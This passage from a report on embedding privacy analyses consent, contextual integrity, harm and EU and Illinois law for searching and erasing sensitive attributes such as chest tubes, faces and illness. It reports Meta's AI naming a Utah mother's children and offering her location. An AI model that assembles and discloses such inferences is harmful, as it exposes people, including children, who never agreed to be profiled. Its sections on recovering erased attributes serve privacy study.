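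Nissenbaum's theory is conservative because it gives established norms the benefit of the doubt. She replies that these norms usually represent a compromise between many interests, and that a different practice can still replace them if a comparison shows it is better. She concedes that critics may call this naive, because powerful people often shape the norms, but she hopes that comparing practices will reveal such cases.

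*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* argues that even neutral judges who apply contextual integrity would probably favour large companies over time. A judge has to find an older context that resembles the new technology, identify its norms and then decide whether a breach serves good purposes. Each step leaves room for argument, and a large company can afford more lawyers and more cases than the person suing it. For example, a search engine resembles a public library, which normally keeps borrowing records private, but Google might persuade a judge that sharing people's search histories helps them with their research.

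This is a prediction about a legal standard that courts have yet to adopt, and Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better. Nissenbaum's five parameters could also support narrow rules, such as a list of permitted recipients, which are less open to dispute than a general appeal to context. Still, the warning also applies outside court, because a custodian that wants to sell access to its embeddings is a poor judge of whether the sale serves the purposes of healthcare.

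### Judging by harm

Another approach is to judge a search by its likely effects on people. Solove's duty to avoid unreasonable risk is one version. This approach doesn't depend on what patients understood when they signed a form, and it can allow a beneficial use nobody foresaw, such as a safety recall.

Privacy harm often comes late and is hard to trace. Someone whose insurance premium rises may never learn that an embedding was the reason. Small disclosures also add up, so a custodian who examines each one separately may miss their combined harm. For this reason, Solove concluded in 2013 that privacy's costs and benefits need to be assessed cumulatively.

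Nissenbaum objects that weighing the patient's interests against those of employers and marketers leaves out what confidentiality is for. A defender of the harm test can answer that patients avoiding their doctors is itself a serious harm. That answer works in principle, but the custodian would have to predict how thousands of people will react to a practice they may not know about. It also doesn't cover a person who finds a stranger's intimate photographs, looks at them and tells nobody. Most people would say that the searcher had wronged the stranger, even if the stranger suffered no consequences.

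### Why agreeing to a post does not cover the inference

Around the start of September 2026, a mother in Utah posted a video of herself and her young daughter singing in the car. None of her posts on the account gave her children's names, according to *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Beneath the video on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?" When she clicked it, the AI named both of her daughters, apparently drawing on years of posts, mostly by relatives. When answering another suggested question, it gave the girls' ages, based partly on a grandmother's post of a newborn.

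The AI then offered to say where the mother lived. By her account in Tech Times UK's *Mum Claims Meta AI Surfaced Deleted Photo, Pieced Together Her Location* (2026), it combined old posts about previous homes with newer information, although the video had no location attached. Meta replied that the feature's answers use only information the user can already access, but accepted that she should not have received the prompts and said it had fixed the problem. Meta admitted that the feature had "missed the mark", according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026). The details come from the mother's screenshots and descriptions. Because she was logged in as herself, they don't establish what a stranger would have seen.

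An answer can disclose something new even if the user could have opened every post behind it, though Meta's defence assumes otherwise. Nissenbaum retells an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person whose confession he ever heard admitted to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest warmly and tells the others that he was the priest's first penitent. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the guest as a murderer, which neither remark reveals on its own. The mother made a similar point when she said, "I didn't ask Facebook to build a profile of my family."

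Nissenbaum describes such inferences as movement up a chain, from data in hand to more revealing data. Companies commonly assume that the rules for the original data also cover whatever they infer from it. On that assumption, a firm allowed to hold someone's weight and step count is also allowed to hold its prediction that the person has heart disease. She argues that heart disease is a different type of information with its own norms, including medical confidentiality, and that those norms still apply when someone infers the diagnosis from other data. She also suggests that the norms might apply down the chain, to the data used to make the inference. If a shop can tell from purchases of toiletries and vitamins that a customer is pregnant, the purchases may deserve some of the protection that people expect for a pregnancy.

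Noticing something is different from recording it systematically, so limits on inference need not forbid ordinary thinking. Companies claim the same freedom to reason about data they lawfully hold as a friend who draws conclusions from a cough in a video. But a company that records the contents of your shopping trolley on ten visits learns much more than ten shoppers who each glance into it on a different day, and the shoppers seldom pass on what they see.

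Another reason consent to a photograph can't cover everything a searcher may infer from its embedding is that the searcher chooses the attribute later, perhaps by training a probe that didn't exist when the person posted it. Some of the inferences will also be wrong. In the earlier example of a search for an illness, 4,950 of the 5,850 people flagged were healthy. They couldn't have agreed to disclose an illness they didn't have, but they may still face the consequences of being labeled ill.

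### Whose consent counts

In August 2026, a security failure at ClarityCheck, a lookup service that offers to "identify anyone in a photo", showed how little consent can mean. *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (Arntz, 2026) explains that users must confirm that they own the image, appear in it or otherwise have permission to upload it. Users can lie when they confirm this.

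The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found more than 9 million of the service's image files in online storage that required no password. Ars Technica's *Reverse-lookup service exposed millions of photos of people’s faces* (2026) reports that the files included pictures of adults, teenagers and children, and that a second mistake exposed email addresses and phone numbers. The website had told users that their searches were "private and secure". According to Information Security Buzz, the service promised in its terms to delete images after 14 days, but some of the files appeared to be older.

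ClarityCheck disputed that the images were publicly exposed, because search engines did not list the link to them. Fowler had found the link in the website's code. The 9 million figure refers to files, not people, and nobody outside the company knows how long the files were accessible.

On ClarityCheck, the people who ticked the consent box were those who uploaded photos to search for someone. According to 9to5Mac's *ClarityCheck people-finder left millions of face photos exposed, likely without their knowledge*, the vast majority of people in the photos probably never agreed. Uploaders can accept the risk that their own search history will leak, but they can't accept that risk for someone else's face. Their agreement to the terms of service gives even less protection to the person they are looking for.

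The ClarityCheck and Meta incidents are evidence of harm from search. No source connects either to concept erasure, and there is little reason to think erasure would have helped. ClarityCheck exposed the photographs themselves, which would have remained readable even if the company had changed any embeddings. The company also denies using facial recognition. Meta's AI seems to have found the children's names and ages in ordinary posts.

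People can also expose others who share an attribute with them. Suppose that 500 of a platform's 100,000 users volunteer that they have an illness and another 500 that they don't. The platform can train a probe on these 1,000 people and apply it to the other 99,000. If one of them refuses to provide a label, the probe works just as well. The Utah children were in a similar position, except that their relatives had posted the facts directly.

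It is more reasonable to separate learning the pattern from applying it than to give all 99,000 people a veto over the probe, which would let a single objector stop research into the disease. The volunteers' consent can justify fitting the probe and publishing, say, how well writing style predicts the illness. Scoring a particular person who never volunteered requires that person's own agreement or some other good reason, such as an urgent danger to them.

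### Five uses of the same operation

In each case below, someone finds or removes a direction in a set of embeddings and then compares what is left. The table shows the result of applying the tests to each use, before accounting for the complications.

| Use | Consent of the data subject | Contextual integrity | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching patients' images for something outside the agreed diagnosis | Absent | Breach | Depends on the searcher |
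| Pooling public court summaries | Absent | Usually no breach | Small |
| Looking for one's own intimate images | Present for the search, absent for the index | No breach by the search | Search reduces harm |
| Looking up a stranger's face | Absent | Breach | From none to severe |
| Inferring users' health from their posts | Nominal | Breach | Depends on what follows |

If patients have agreed to let their images be used for research on collapsed lungs, a detector for collapsed lungs passes the tests of consent, context and harm. A participating hospital that uses the same image embeddings to find out who had a chest tube fails the first two tests and may also cause harm. The tests conflict when the original hospital searches for chest tubes to recall a faulty model of tube. Strict consent would require it to contact all 100,000 patients to find the 1,000 affected, and some would not reply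 in time. The context and harm tests favour the search because the recall is part of healthcare and prevents injuries. Solove's weaker form of consent also favours it, because patients reasonably expect their hospital to warn them.

People who take part in a lawsuit usually can't choose whether the court publishes its decision, so requiring their consent would stop most legal research. Nissenbaum objects to treating all public records as equally public, because a file that anyone can search online reaches far more people than a paper file in a courthouse. But a researcher who removes information about language from representations to match German and Italian court summaries learns nothing new about the parties. The researcher is studying the law, which is a large part of why courts publish decisions.

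The same edit might reveal a party's identity if the researcher added newspaper articles to the pool. Fan and colleagues used it to match news reports of the same event as well as court summaries, so it might also match a judgment that omits a party's name with an article that includes it. Nobody has reported testing this. If it worked, the type of information would change from a ruling to a person's identity, and the court's decision to omit the name would count strongly against the search.

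**One's own intimate images.** A face search can help someone who fears that a former partner has published intimate photographs of them, even if the pictures carry no name to search for. PimEyes, a face search engine founded by two programmers in Poland in 2017, describes this kind of self-protection as its purpose. On its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, it invites people to "discover where your images appear online" and offers alerts and help with removal requests. The searcher is the data subject, and finding the pictures is the first step towards getting them taken down.

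The search works only because PimEyes, which advertises an index of more than 10 billion images, has already analysed the faces of many other people. Someone who thinks consent is always required can approve of the query and still object to the index. Contextual integrity gives a less absolute answer, because an index that returned results only to the people pictured would be very different from one open to everybody.

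The face search engine PimEyes calls itself "available for everyone" and advertises to private investigators. Its most expensive plan allows unlimited daily searches, far more than most people need to keep track of one face. Uploading a photograph doesn't prove that the uploader is the person in it. Michigan Public (2023) reported that TikTok users were using the service to identify strangers, including a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert. The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022) described how PimEyes finds obscure photographs that would otherwise have been almost impossible to find.

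Thousands of people could see the cameraman without learning his name, and he couldn't know who was looking him up, so consent and context both count against the search. The harm test is inconclusive, because the video may not have affected him, but the same kind of search could lead a stalker to someone's home. PimEyes' owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, relied on this difference when he said, according to LADbible, "It is the user who is the stalker, not the search engine." He accepted that the company has to minimise the risks, and said it bans suspicious accounts and lets people opt out.

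The harm does depend on the user, as Gobronidze says, but PimEyes can't tell from a photograph why someone uploaded it, and it chose to let anyone search for any face. People can opt out only if they know the service exists. Some users have legitimate reasons to check a stranger's picture, such as suspecting a dating profile is a scam, but Arntz points out that an ordinary reverse image search can show whether the picture appears elsewhere without naming everyone in it.

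A platform that infers heart disease from its users' posts can claim that they consented by accepting its terms. Solove would regard this consent as fictitious, and Nissenbaum would apply the norms for medical information, under which a social network should not know the diagnosis. The harm depends on whether the platform, for example, sells the prediction to an insurer or privately advises the user to see a doctor.

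The private advice is the hardest of these cases. It might save lives, but it would also alarm many healthy people and create a list of suspected heart patients at a company with no duty of medical confidentiality. The platform could resolve most of this conflict by asking each user separately whether it may check their posts for signs of heart disease and tell only them. Users would then know what the platform would infer, who would receive the result and what it would be used for. Consent is much more convincing when it concerns one specific inference than when it covers anything a model might find.

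### When removal does the harm

Removing an attribute doesn't expose anyone, as searching for it can, but it can still harm people who are better off when others can see the attribute. Suppose a blood value below 130 indicates anaemia in men and a value below 120 indicates it in women. At 125, a man needs treatment but a woman doesn't. A model that receives the value without any trace of sex has to give both patients the same answer and will be wrong about one of them. The recipient could ask for each patient's sex separately, but then removing it from the embeddings would no longer hide it from that recipient.

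Erasing sensitive information can harm the people it is meant to protect. In the chest X-rays, LEACE made it much harder for a linear detector to find collapsed lungs in patients who had a tube, the patients whose treatment history LEACE was meant to hide. He et al. treat such losses as reduced performance on the authorised task, but they also harm particular patients. Some might prefer a better diagnosis to having their tube hidden. Custodians seldom ask them, and patients would find the risks of an edit as hard to judge as those of a search.

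Removal can also conceal discrimination. Suppose a detector finds a disease in 450 of 500 sick men but only 300 of 500 sick women. An auditor who doesn't know the patients' sex can try to infer it from the embeddings with a probe. The table shows what the auditor would find if the probe's mistakes were unrelated to the detector's.

| Embeddings the auditor receives | Detected among those classified as men | Detected among those classified as women | Apparent gap |
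|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, probe right 90% of the time | 87% | 63% | 24 points |
| Sex removed, probe right 50% of the time | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The real gap is 30 points. With groups of equal size, an audit that uses a probe with accuracy a measures (2a − 1) times the real gap. Successful erasure lowers a to 0.5, so the measured gap falls to zero. The detector still misses 200 sick women and 50 sick men after the edit.

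An auditor who infers patients' sex in this way does the same thing as an attacker, and the patients have not specifically agreed to it. The audit again differs in who receives the information and why, since checking that a detector works for women serves the aims of healthcare. A company that wanted to avoid such a check could remove sex from the embeddings and present the edit as a privacy measure. A custodian acting in good faith can give the auditor the recorded sex in confidence, which would show the full 30-point gap without any guessing.

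## What the law says about sensitive labels, inferences and face search

A hospital that gives an auditor its patients' recorded sex, or sends edited embeddings to outside researchers, must follow data protection law. In the European Union this is mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, or information about an identified or identifiable person. The hospital needs a legal basis for anything it does with such data, and stricter rules apply to sensitive facts such as illness and ethnic origin.

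### Are embeddings personal data?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, gives the most recent official account of the test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation in July. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. A chest X-ray embedding clearly relates to the patient because it describes their body.

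It is harder to determine whether anyone can identify the patient. Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. The risk of identification need not be zero, but it has to be insignificant in practice. This depends on the means somebody is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, technology and other information they can get.

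The same data can therefore be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, as the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte could not tell who wrote them without further information. The Court held that such data are not personal for everyone in every case, because otherwise the test of identifiability would be "deprived of any practical effect", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025). But the agency still had to tell people that it would share their comments, because that duty depends on whether the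 agency could identify them when it collected the data, not on whether Deloitte could do so later.

The EDPB applies this reasoning to a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the excerpts identify nobody by themselves, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. If the institute instead works on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's ability to identify the patients counts for both the hospital and the institute. In either case, the hospital has to keep treating its copy as personal data.

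Embeddings are difficult to make anonymous. The draft guidelines contain three criteria, and data that meet all of them are safely anonymous.

- **No record isolation.** No combination of values is unique to one person. A list of 768 numbers computed from one X-ray almost certainly is unique, so embeddings of individual people will normally fail.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person. In the tests by Bajar and colleagues, a second brain scan was often enough to find the right patient's embedding.
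- **No inference.** Nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data and goes beyond what general knowledge would reveal.

An embedding that fails one criterion because it is unique may still be anonymous for a researcher who has no other scans of the patients and no realistic way to get them. But the custodian can't rely on a contract alone to stop the researcher from trying. The EDPB treats such clauses as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. It also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify the patients. If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who can identify them, the data become personal for the recipient too.

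The EDPB also regards a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. The participating hospital in the study by He and colleagues can recognise the embeddings of its own patients, so for that hospital the whole collection would count as personal data unless it handles those patients' embeddings separately.

To check whether an inference is meaningful, the custodian can repeat it on a version of the data made without the person's record. If the inference works equally well, it came from patterns in the population. Jayaraman and Evans proposed a similar comparison with imputation. A probe that detects a chest tube from a patient's own embedding would not pass this check if someone can also work out whose embedding it is.

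Erasing an attribute is therefore different from making data anonymous. After LEACE has removed the tube, the edited vector is still unique and may still match another scan of the same patient. Conversely, a vector that nobody can trace to a patient may still reveal that its unknown owner had a tube. A custodian who has only erased attributes shouldn't advertise the result as "anonymous" or "de-identified", terms that the EDPB wants controllers to avoid while people remain identifiable. (A controller, in the GDPR, is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The custodian usually has this role.)

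The definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The member states rejected this change in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on the final text could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. The member states also want new rules on using sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models.

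### May a custodian use sensitive labels to fit an eraser?

Most erasers need examples labelled with the attribute they remove. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exemption applies. According to the notes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, these categories cover health, sex life, sexual orientation, race and ethnic origin, political views, religion and philosophical convictions, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify a person. Only some of the attributes that researchers have erased are on this list.

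| Attribute | Special category? |
|---|---|
| Presence of a chest tube | Yes, as health data |
| Sex or age | No |
| Dialect, as a stand-in for race | Probably, because it can reveal ethnic origin |
| First language | Not in itself, though it may suggest ethnic origin |
| Face embedding | Yes, if its purpose is to identify someone |

An employer who uses applicants' sex to fit an eraser needs an ordinary legal basis but not an Article 9 exemption. A custodian who uses labels for chest tubes or ethnic origin needs both. The exemptions include explicit consent for a specified purpose, medical care, scientific research with safeguards, and a substantial public interest laid down in law.

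Having patients' treatment records doesn't entitle a hospital to use them for any purpose. The EDPB points out that anonymising data counts as processing, so it needs a legal basis and, for sensitive data, an exemption. These can be the same as for the earlier processing if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. The same reasoning presumably applies to erasure. A hospital should easily be able to justify fitting an eraser for a research project that already has a valid exemption, but it would need a new justification to fit one in order to sell embeddings of patients' X-rays.

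The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, adds an exception for correcting bias. The exception originally applied only to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and the organisations that use them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. One reason for the extension was that biased scoring tools can keep people from getting public permits or licences even when the tools don't count as high-risk.

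The National Law Review reported that European privacy regulators asked lawmakers during the negotiations to allow this use of sensitive data only where strictly necessary. The final text contains that limit and six conditions, which affect anyone fitting an eraser.

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively. H-SAL, the method that uses people's self-descriptions instead of labels, makes this harder to argue. A custodian could reply that it still needs labels to check whether the disparities have shrunk.
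2. The custodian has to limit reuse by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people may see the data, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party may receive or access the data. An outside auditor who wants to check for racial bias apparently can't obtain applicants' recorded ethnic origin through this exception, although sex is not a special category and the condition doesn't cover it.
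5. The custodian has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may then have no labels left to test whether the eraser still works on next year's applicants.
6. Its records have to explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The exception depends on why the custodian uses people's data and doesn't require their consent. An employer can use the exception to stop a hiring model from favouring one ethnic group. A hospital that removes information about chest tubes from embeddings to protect its patients' privacy is not correcting bias, so it needs another exemption, even if it runs the same code as the employer. Article 4a doesn't require the newly covered organisations to look for bias, so they can lawfully decide not to collect any labels.

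### Does an inferred attribute count as sensitive?

In 2022, the Court of Justice held that the stricter rules in Article 9 of the GDPR cover data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact by reasoning or by comparison with other data. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their interests. An authority published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A partner's name isn't on the list in Article 9, but together with the official's own name it can reveal sexual orientation. The Court relied on the word "revealing" in Article 9 and on the GDPR's aim of protecting people well, which a narrow reading would undermine.

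Later judgments made it harder to avoid the rule by arguing that an inference is only probable. In a 2023 case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though a customer might have bought them for someone else. In the earlier example of a search for an illness, the 4,950 healthy people who were flagged would therefore have the same protection as the 900 who were ill.

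None of these cases concerned embeddings, and the reasoning is awkward to apply to them. If every vector from which a probe could predict an illness were health data, most embeddings of people's faces, voices and writing would probably qualify, and few companies could lawfully store them. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain its aims, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them with technical means that can uniquely identify a person. A court might likewise distinguish an unexamined embedding from a list of people ranked by illness, which falls much more clearly under Article 9.

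The EDPB notes that, under the 2023 judgment, a dataset that mixes sensitive and other data counts as sensitive as a whole when nobody can process the parts separately. An ordinary embedding fits this description well, since the same numbers encode a patient's illness and everything else. If an eraser really separated them, the remaining data might fall outside the special categories, but this argument is untested. It would be weak for LEACE applied to the chest X-rays, because a neural network could still detect the tube.

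Sensitive data can be used without explicit consent if the person they describe has "manifestly" made them public. The exemption applies only if that person did so, so a grandmother's post about a child's illness would not qualify. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024 the Court ruled that this did not allow Facebook's owner to process other data about his orientation for advertising. The EDPB's July 2026 draft on web scraping allows no general exemption for sensitive data collected by accident, according to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*.

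### May a company index faces for search?

The AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban makes no exception for consent or a good purpose, so a company can't lawfully scrape billions of faces even if some customers will use the index to find their own intimate images. But it applies only to building face databases by scraping, so it doesn't cover a hospital that searches its own patients' photographs or a service that indexes only people who have enrolled. Databases of voices and image collections that nobody uses to recognise people are also outside the ban.

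In October 2026, the face search engine PimEyes was still available in Germany and cost 32.90 euros a month for up to 75 searches a day. Koever (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), wrote that the rule seemed made for this service. PimEyes measures the faces it finds on the web and compares them with the face in an uploaded picture, so Koever thinks it very likely relies on the prohibited technology. No authority has officially decided whether it does. An operator might argue that ordinary software gathers the pictures and AI only compares them later, but that defence would be weak if the AI also adds each new face to the index.

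For more than a year, Germany had no authority in charge of enforcing the ban. A law passed in summer 2026 gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency can demand documents and open an investigation on its own initiative. It told Koever that it had received one complaint about PimEyes, and declined to comment on current or planned proceedings. An investigation may be under way, but the service had not changed.

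Data protection authorities can act without relying on the AI Act, because a face template made to identify someone is biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2024, the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face database for the police from online photographs, €30.5 million. The GDPR allows such processing with explicit consent, but no company could obtain that from everyone whose face appears on the web.

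### The consent rule in Illinois

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 9, and some of its strongest protection for faces comes from a state law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's face geometry, the act requires it to explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a written release. The company can't sell the scan even with a release.

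People can sue under the Act themselves, unlike a ban that depends on the Bundesnetzagentur for enforcement. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a claim on behalf of a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken, and held that people can sue over a violation without showing any further injury. Since an amendment in August 2024, a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes damages only once. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under the Act by agreeing not to give most private companies in the United States access to its database.

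The Act covers far fewer attributes than the GDPR. It protects certain physical identifiers, such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans, but has no rule about inferring an illness or a religion from someone's posts. It expressly excludes X-rays and MRI scans made for diagnosis or treatment, and information derived from them. The hospital's chest X-ray embeddings would therefore fall outside the Act, although federal medical privacy rules may apply.

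The legal result for face embeddings can again depend on whether they can identify a person. Clayton Zellmer, who had never used Facebook, sued its owner for computing "face signatures", which are strings of numbers, from photographs his friends had uploaded. A federal appeals court decided in 2024 that the Act protects non-users too, so his friends' agreement to Facebook's terms could not replace his own. He still lost, because the evidence showed that these signatures could not identify him. This defence would be harder to make for an embedding that a search engine stores to recognise the same face later.

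### When the law requires a result from the model

Whether and how these rules apply to LEACE or a learned search transformation depends only on the data it processes and what it is used for. They don't require a particular matrix or forbid computing one. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act goes further for image generators, because it requires some of them to prevent a certain output.

It prohibits AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies to a provider if the system is intended to produce such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only if they intend to make such images. Unlike this ban, the scraping ban does not mention consent.

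The European Union lists examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Removing a concept from the model's weights is not among them, but the list is open, so other measures can qualify if they demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A developer who relied on concept removal would therefore have to test it against people trying to bring the content back. If users get around it, the developer has to take reasonable corrective steps. What is reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the model, since it can't edit copies that other people have already downloaded.

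## Deciding what to release and which safeguards to use

A custodian can't take back edited embeddings once others have downloaded them, so it has to decide beforehand what to release. It could release the method for fitting an eraser, a fitted eraser, the edited embeddings, or access to a search index.

| Release | What an honest user gains | What a searcher without permission gains |
|---|---|---|
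| Method | Can fit erasers to other data and check the custodian's work | Very little, without embeddings and examples of the attribute |
| Fitted eraser | Can edit new embeddings without collecting sensitive labels | A ready-made probe for unedited embeddings from the same model |
| Edited embeddings | Can train the permitted detector | Unlimited offline attempts to find what the edit left behind |
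| Search index | Can find comparable cases without holding the vectors | Rankings by any attribute that the interface allows |

There is little reason to keep the method secret. The LEACE formula fits on one line, and the code for LEACE and H-SAL is already public. Secrecy would mostly hinder people who want to check whether an edit works. There is more reason to withhold a fitted eraser, because it contains information learned from the custodian's sensitive labels.

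### What a fitted eraser discloses

For an attribute with two values, the formula in *LEACE* simplifies. Let c be the covariance between embedding and label, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and let w = Σ⁻¹c. The part that the eraser removes from an embedding x is

x − r(x) = [w · (x − E[X]) / (w · c)] c.

The vector w holds the weights of the best least-squares predictor of the attribute, so the eraser contains a trained linear probe. In the earlier two-number example, subtracting the LEACE matrix from the identity matrix gives the rows (0.5, 1) and (0.25, 0.5). Both are multiples of (1, 2), so anyone with the matrix can rank unedited embeddings by x₁ + 2x₂. Swapping the labels produces the same eraser, so the matrix doesn't show which end of the ranking means "chest tube", but a few known cases would probably be enough to tell.

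A fitted eraser can help someone read or change the attribute it was built to remove. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how a language model's information about a concept divides between the directions an eraser removes and the rest of the representation. The paper treats the two parts as statistically independent, which excludes clues from correlated features. Under that assumption, the two amounts add up to the total, so if an eraser leaves almost no information behind, the part it removes must contain almost all of it. For verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural), LEACE removed a single direction that contained a large share of the information. By changing the component along one such direction, the researchers could also control whether two models produced singular or plural verbs, though this failed for grammatical gender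 in French.

Disclosing the LEACE matrix matters only if the recipient has unedited embeddings. Applying LEACE again to edited embeddings doesn't change them, so someone who has only those can't use the matrix to recover what was removed. But if the embedding model is public, anyone with suitable X-rays can use it to make unedited embeddings.

The density-matching eraser of Saillenfest and Lemberger is a single projection. If it keeps 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, it reveals only that gender lies somewhere among the other 618, which narrows a search very little. An encoder-decoder eraser could disclose much more, because someone with both halves could decode an edited vector with each possible label and see which result is closest to the original. The custodian should therefore release only the encoder.

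Withholding a LEACE eraser doesn't keep w secret if the edited embeddings are released. LEACE gives every edited vector the same value of w · r(x). A recipient with more vectors than dimensions can look for the direction in which the vectors never vary, which is w if the original embeddings varied in every direction. In the example, the edited embeddings all lie along (2, −1), and the perpendicular direction is (1, 2), which is the probe. The custodian could disguise w by applying a secret rotation to all the vectors, which preserves the distances and cosines between them. But a participating hospital that can compute unedited embeddings for enough of its own patients could still work out w by comparing them with the released versions.

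### Is the eraser worth withholding?

One argument against keeping the directions secret is that searchers can find them again themselves. A pair of photographs was enough to sort faces by age, and six labelled images per category were enough to train a search by chosen attributes. Shao and colleagues found useful directions from people's self-descriptions, without attribute labels.

This argument is strong for obvious attributes and weaker for faint ones. Suppose a searcher has n labelled embeddings of d numbers each, half of them with the attribute, and uses the difference between the two whitened averages as a search direction. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the best possible linear probe has an AUROC of a, the searcher can expect about

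Φ(z / √(1 + 2d / (nz²))), where z = Φ⁻¹(a).

The table gives the results for embeddings of 768 numbers.

| Labelled examples | Faint attribute (best probe 0.90) | Obvious attribute (best probe 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Real searchers can often do better, because many attributes lie along directions in which embeddings vary a lot, and a well-chosen classifier uses this. Still, each chest tube eraser used about 11,000 labelled X-rays. A hospital with its own treatment records could repeat that work, but an insurer without such records might not be able to.

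Withholding the eraser therefore makes sense when the attribute is only weakly present in the vectors, its labels are scarce and the custodian isn't releasing LEACE-edited vectors. Withholding it does little to protect sex or language. A partner that has to edit new data needs the eraser, and an online editing service is no safer than sharing it, because a user can subtract the returned vector from the submitted one to recover the removed part.

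### What the usual safeguards miss

Editing embeddings before building an index keeps the unedited vectors away from searchers, but it hides only the attributes that the custodian chose, and only from predictors that the eraser can stop. If the search results show the X-ray or the medical report, searchers can still find an erased attribute there, such as the presence of a tube, so the custodian has to remove it from those items too.

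In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) propose a test for whether cleaning a document has removed a secret. The test compares the cleaned document with two versions of another document known to contain the secret, one cleaned and one uncleaned. If the first document is closer to the uncleaned version, it may still contain traces of the secret. The test found such traces in every setting they tried, including when four standard tools removed personal details from 1,841 emails that mentioned the Enron executive Ken Lay. For three of the tools, the worst case included an email that still contained his name. In the worst case for the fourth, the tool removed his name but left facts that identified him. Passing the test does not guarantee that the secret is gone, because the result depends on the model that measures similarity. In an experiment with an invented person,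 an ordinary model missed links that a model trained on information about that person found. The method also assumes that the original documents stay private.

Deleting the originals stops the custodian, or someone who breaks into its systems, from computing new embeddings from them. It doesn't affect copies elsewhere, and embeddings can preserve the content of a deleted text. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called Vec2Text that rebuilt up to 92% of a 32-token text from its embedding (a token is a word or part of one). Deletion also prevents the custodian from refitting a faulty eraser. A hospital usually has to keep its patients' images for their care, so it can realistically delete only spare copies and unedited vectors.

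A custodian can offer a fixed set of searches and refuse vectors that users make themselves. But searches for permitted attributes can still reveal forbidden ones. In the chest X-rays, for example, a search for collapsed lungs would find most of the patients with a tube. If the index accepts arbitrary vectors and returns exact dot products, a user can calculate a stored vector of 768 numbers from 768 linearly independent queries. The custodian can make this harder by returning only the order of the results and limiting the number of queries.

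An access agreement gives the custodian grounds to act against a recipient who searches for chest tubes, and a log may provide the evidence. Neither works on a downloaded copy, which the recipient can search without leaving a record. Logs are also useful only if someone reads them, and they are themselves sensitive because they may show which doctor looked for patients with which illness.

### Adding noise and preventing reconstruction

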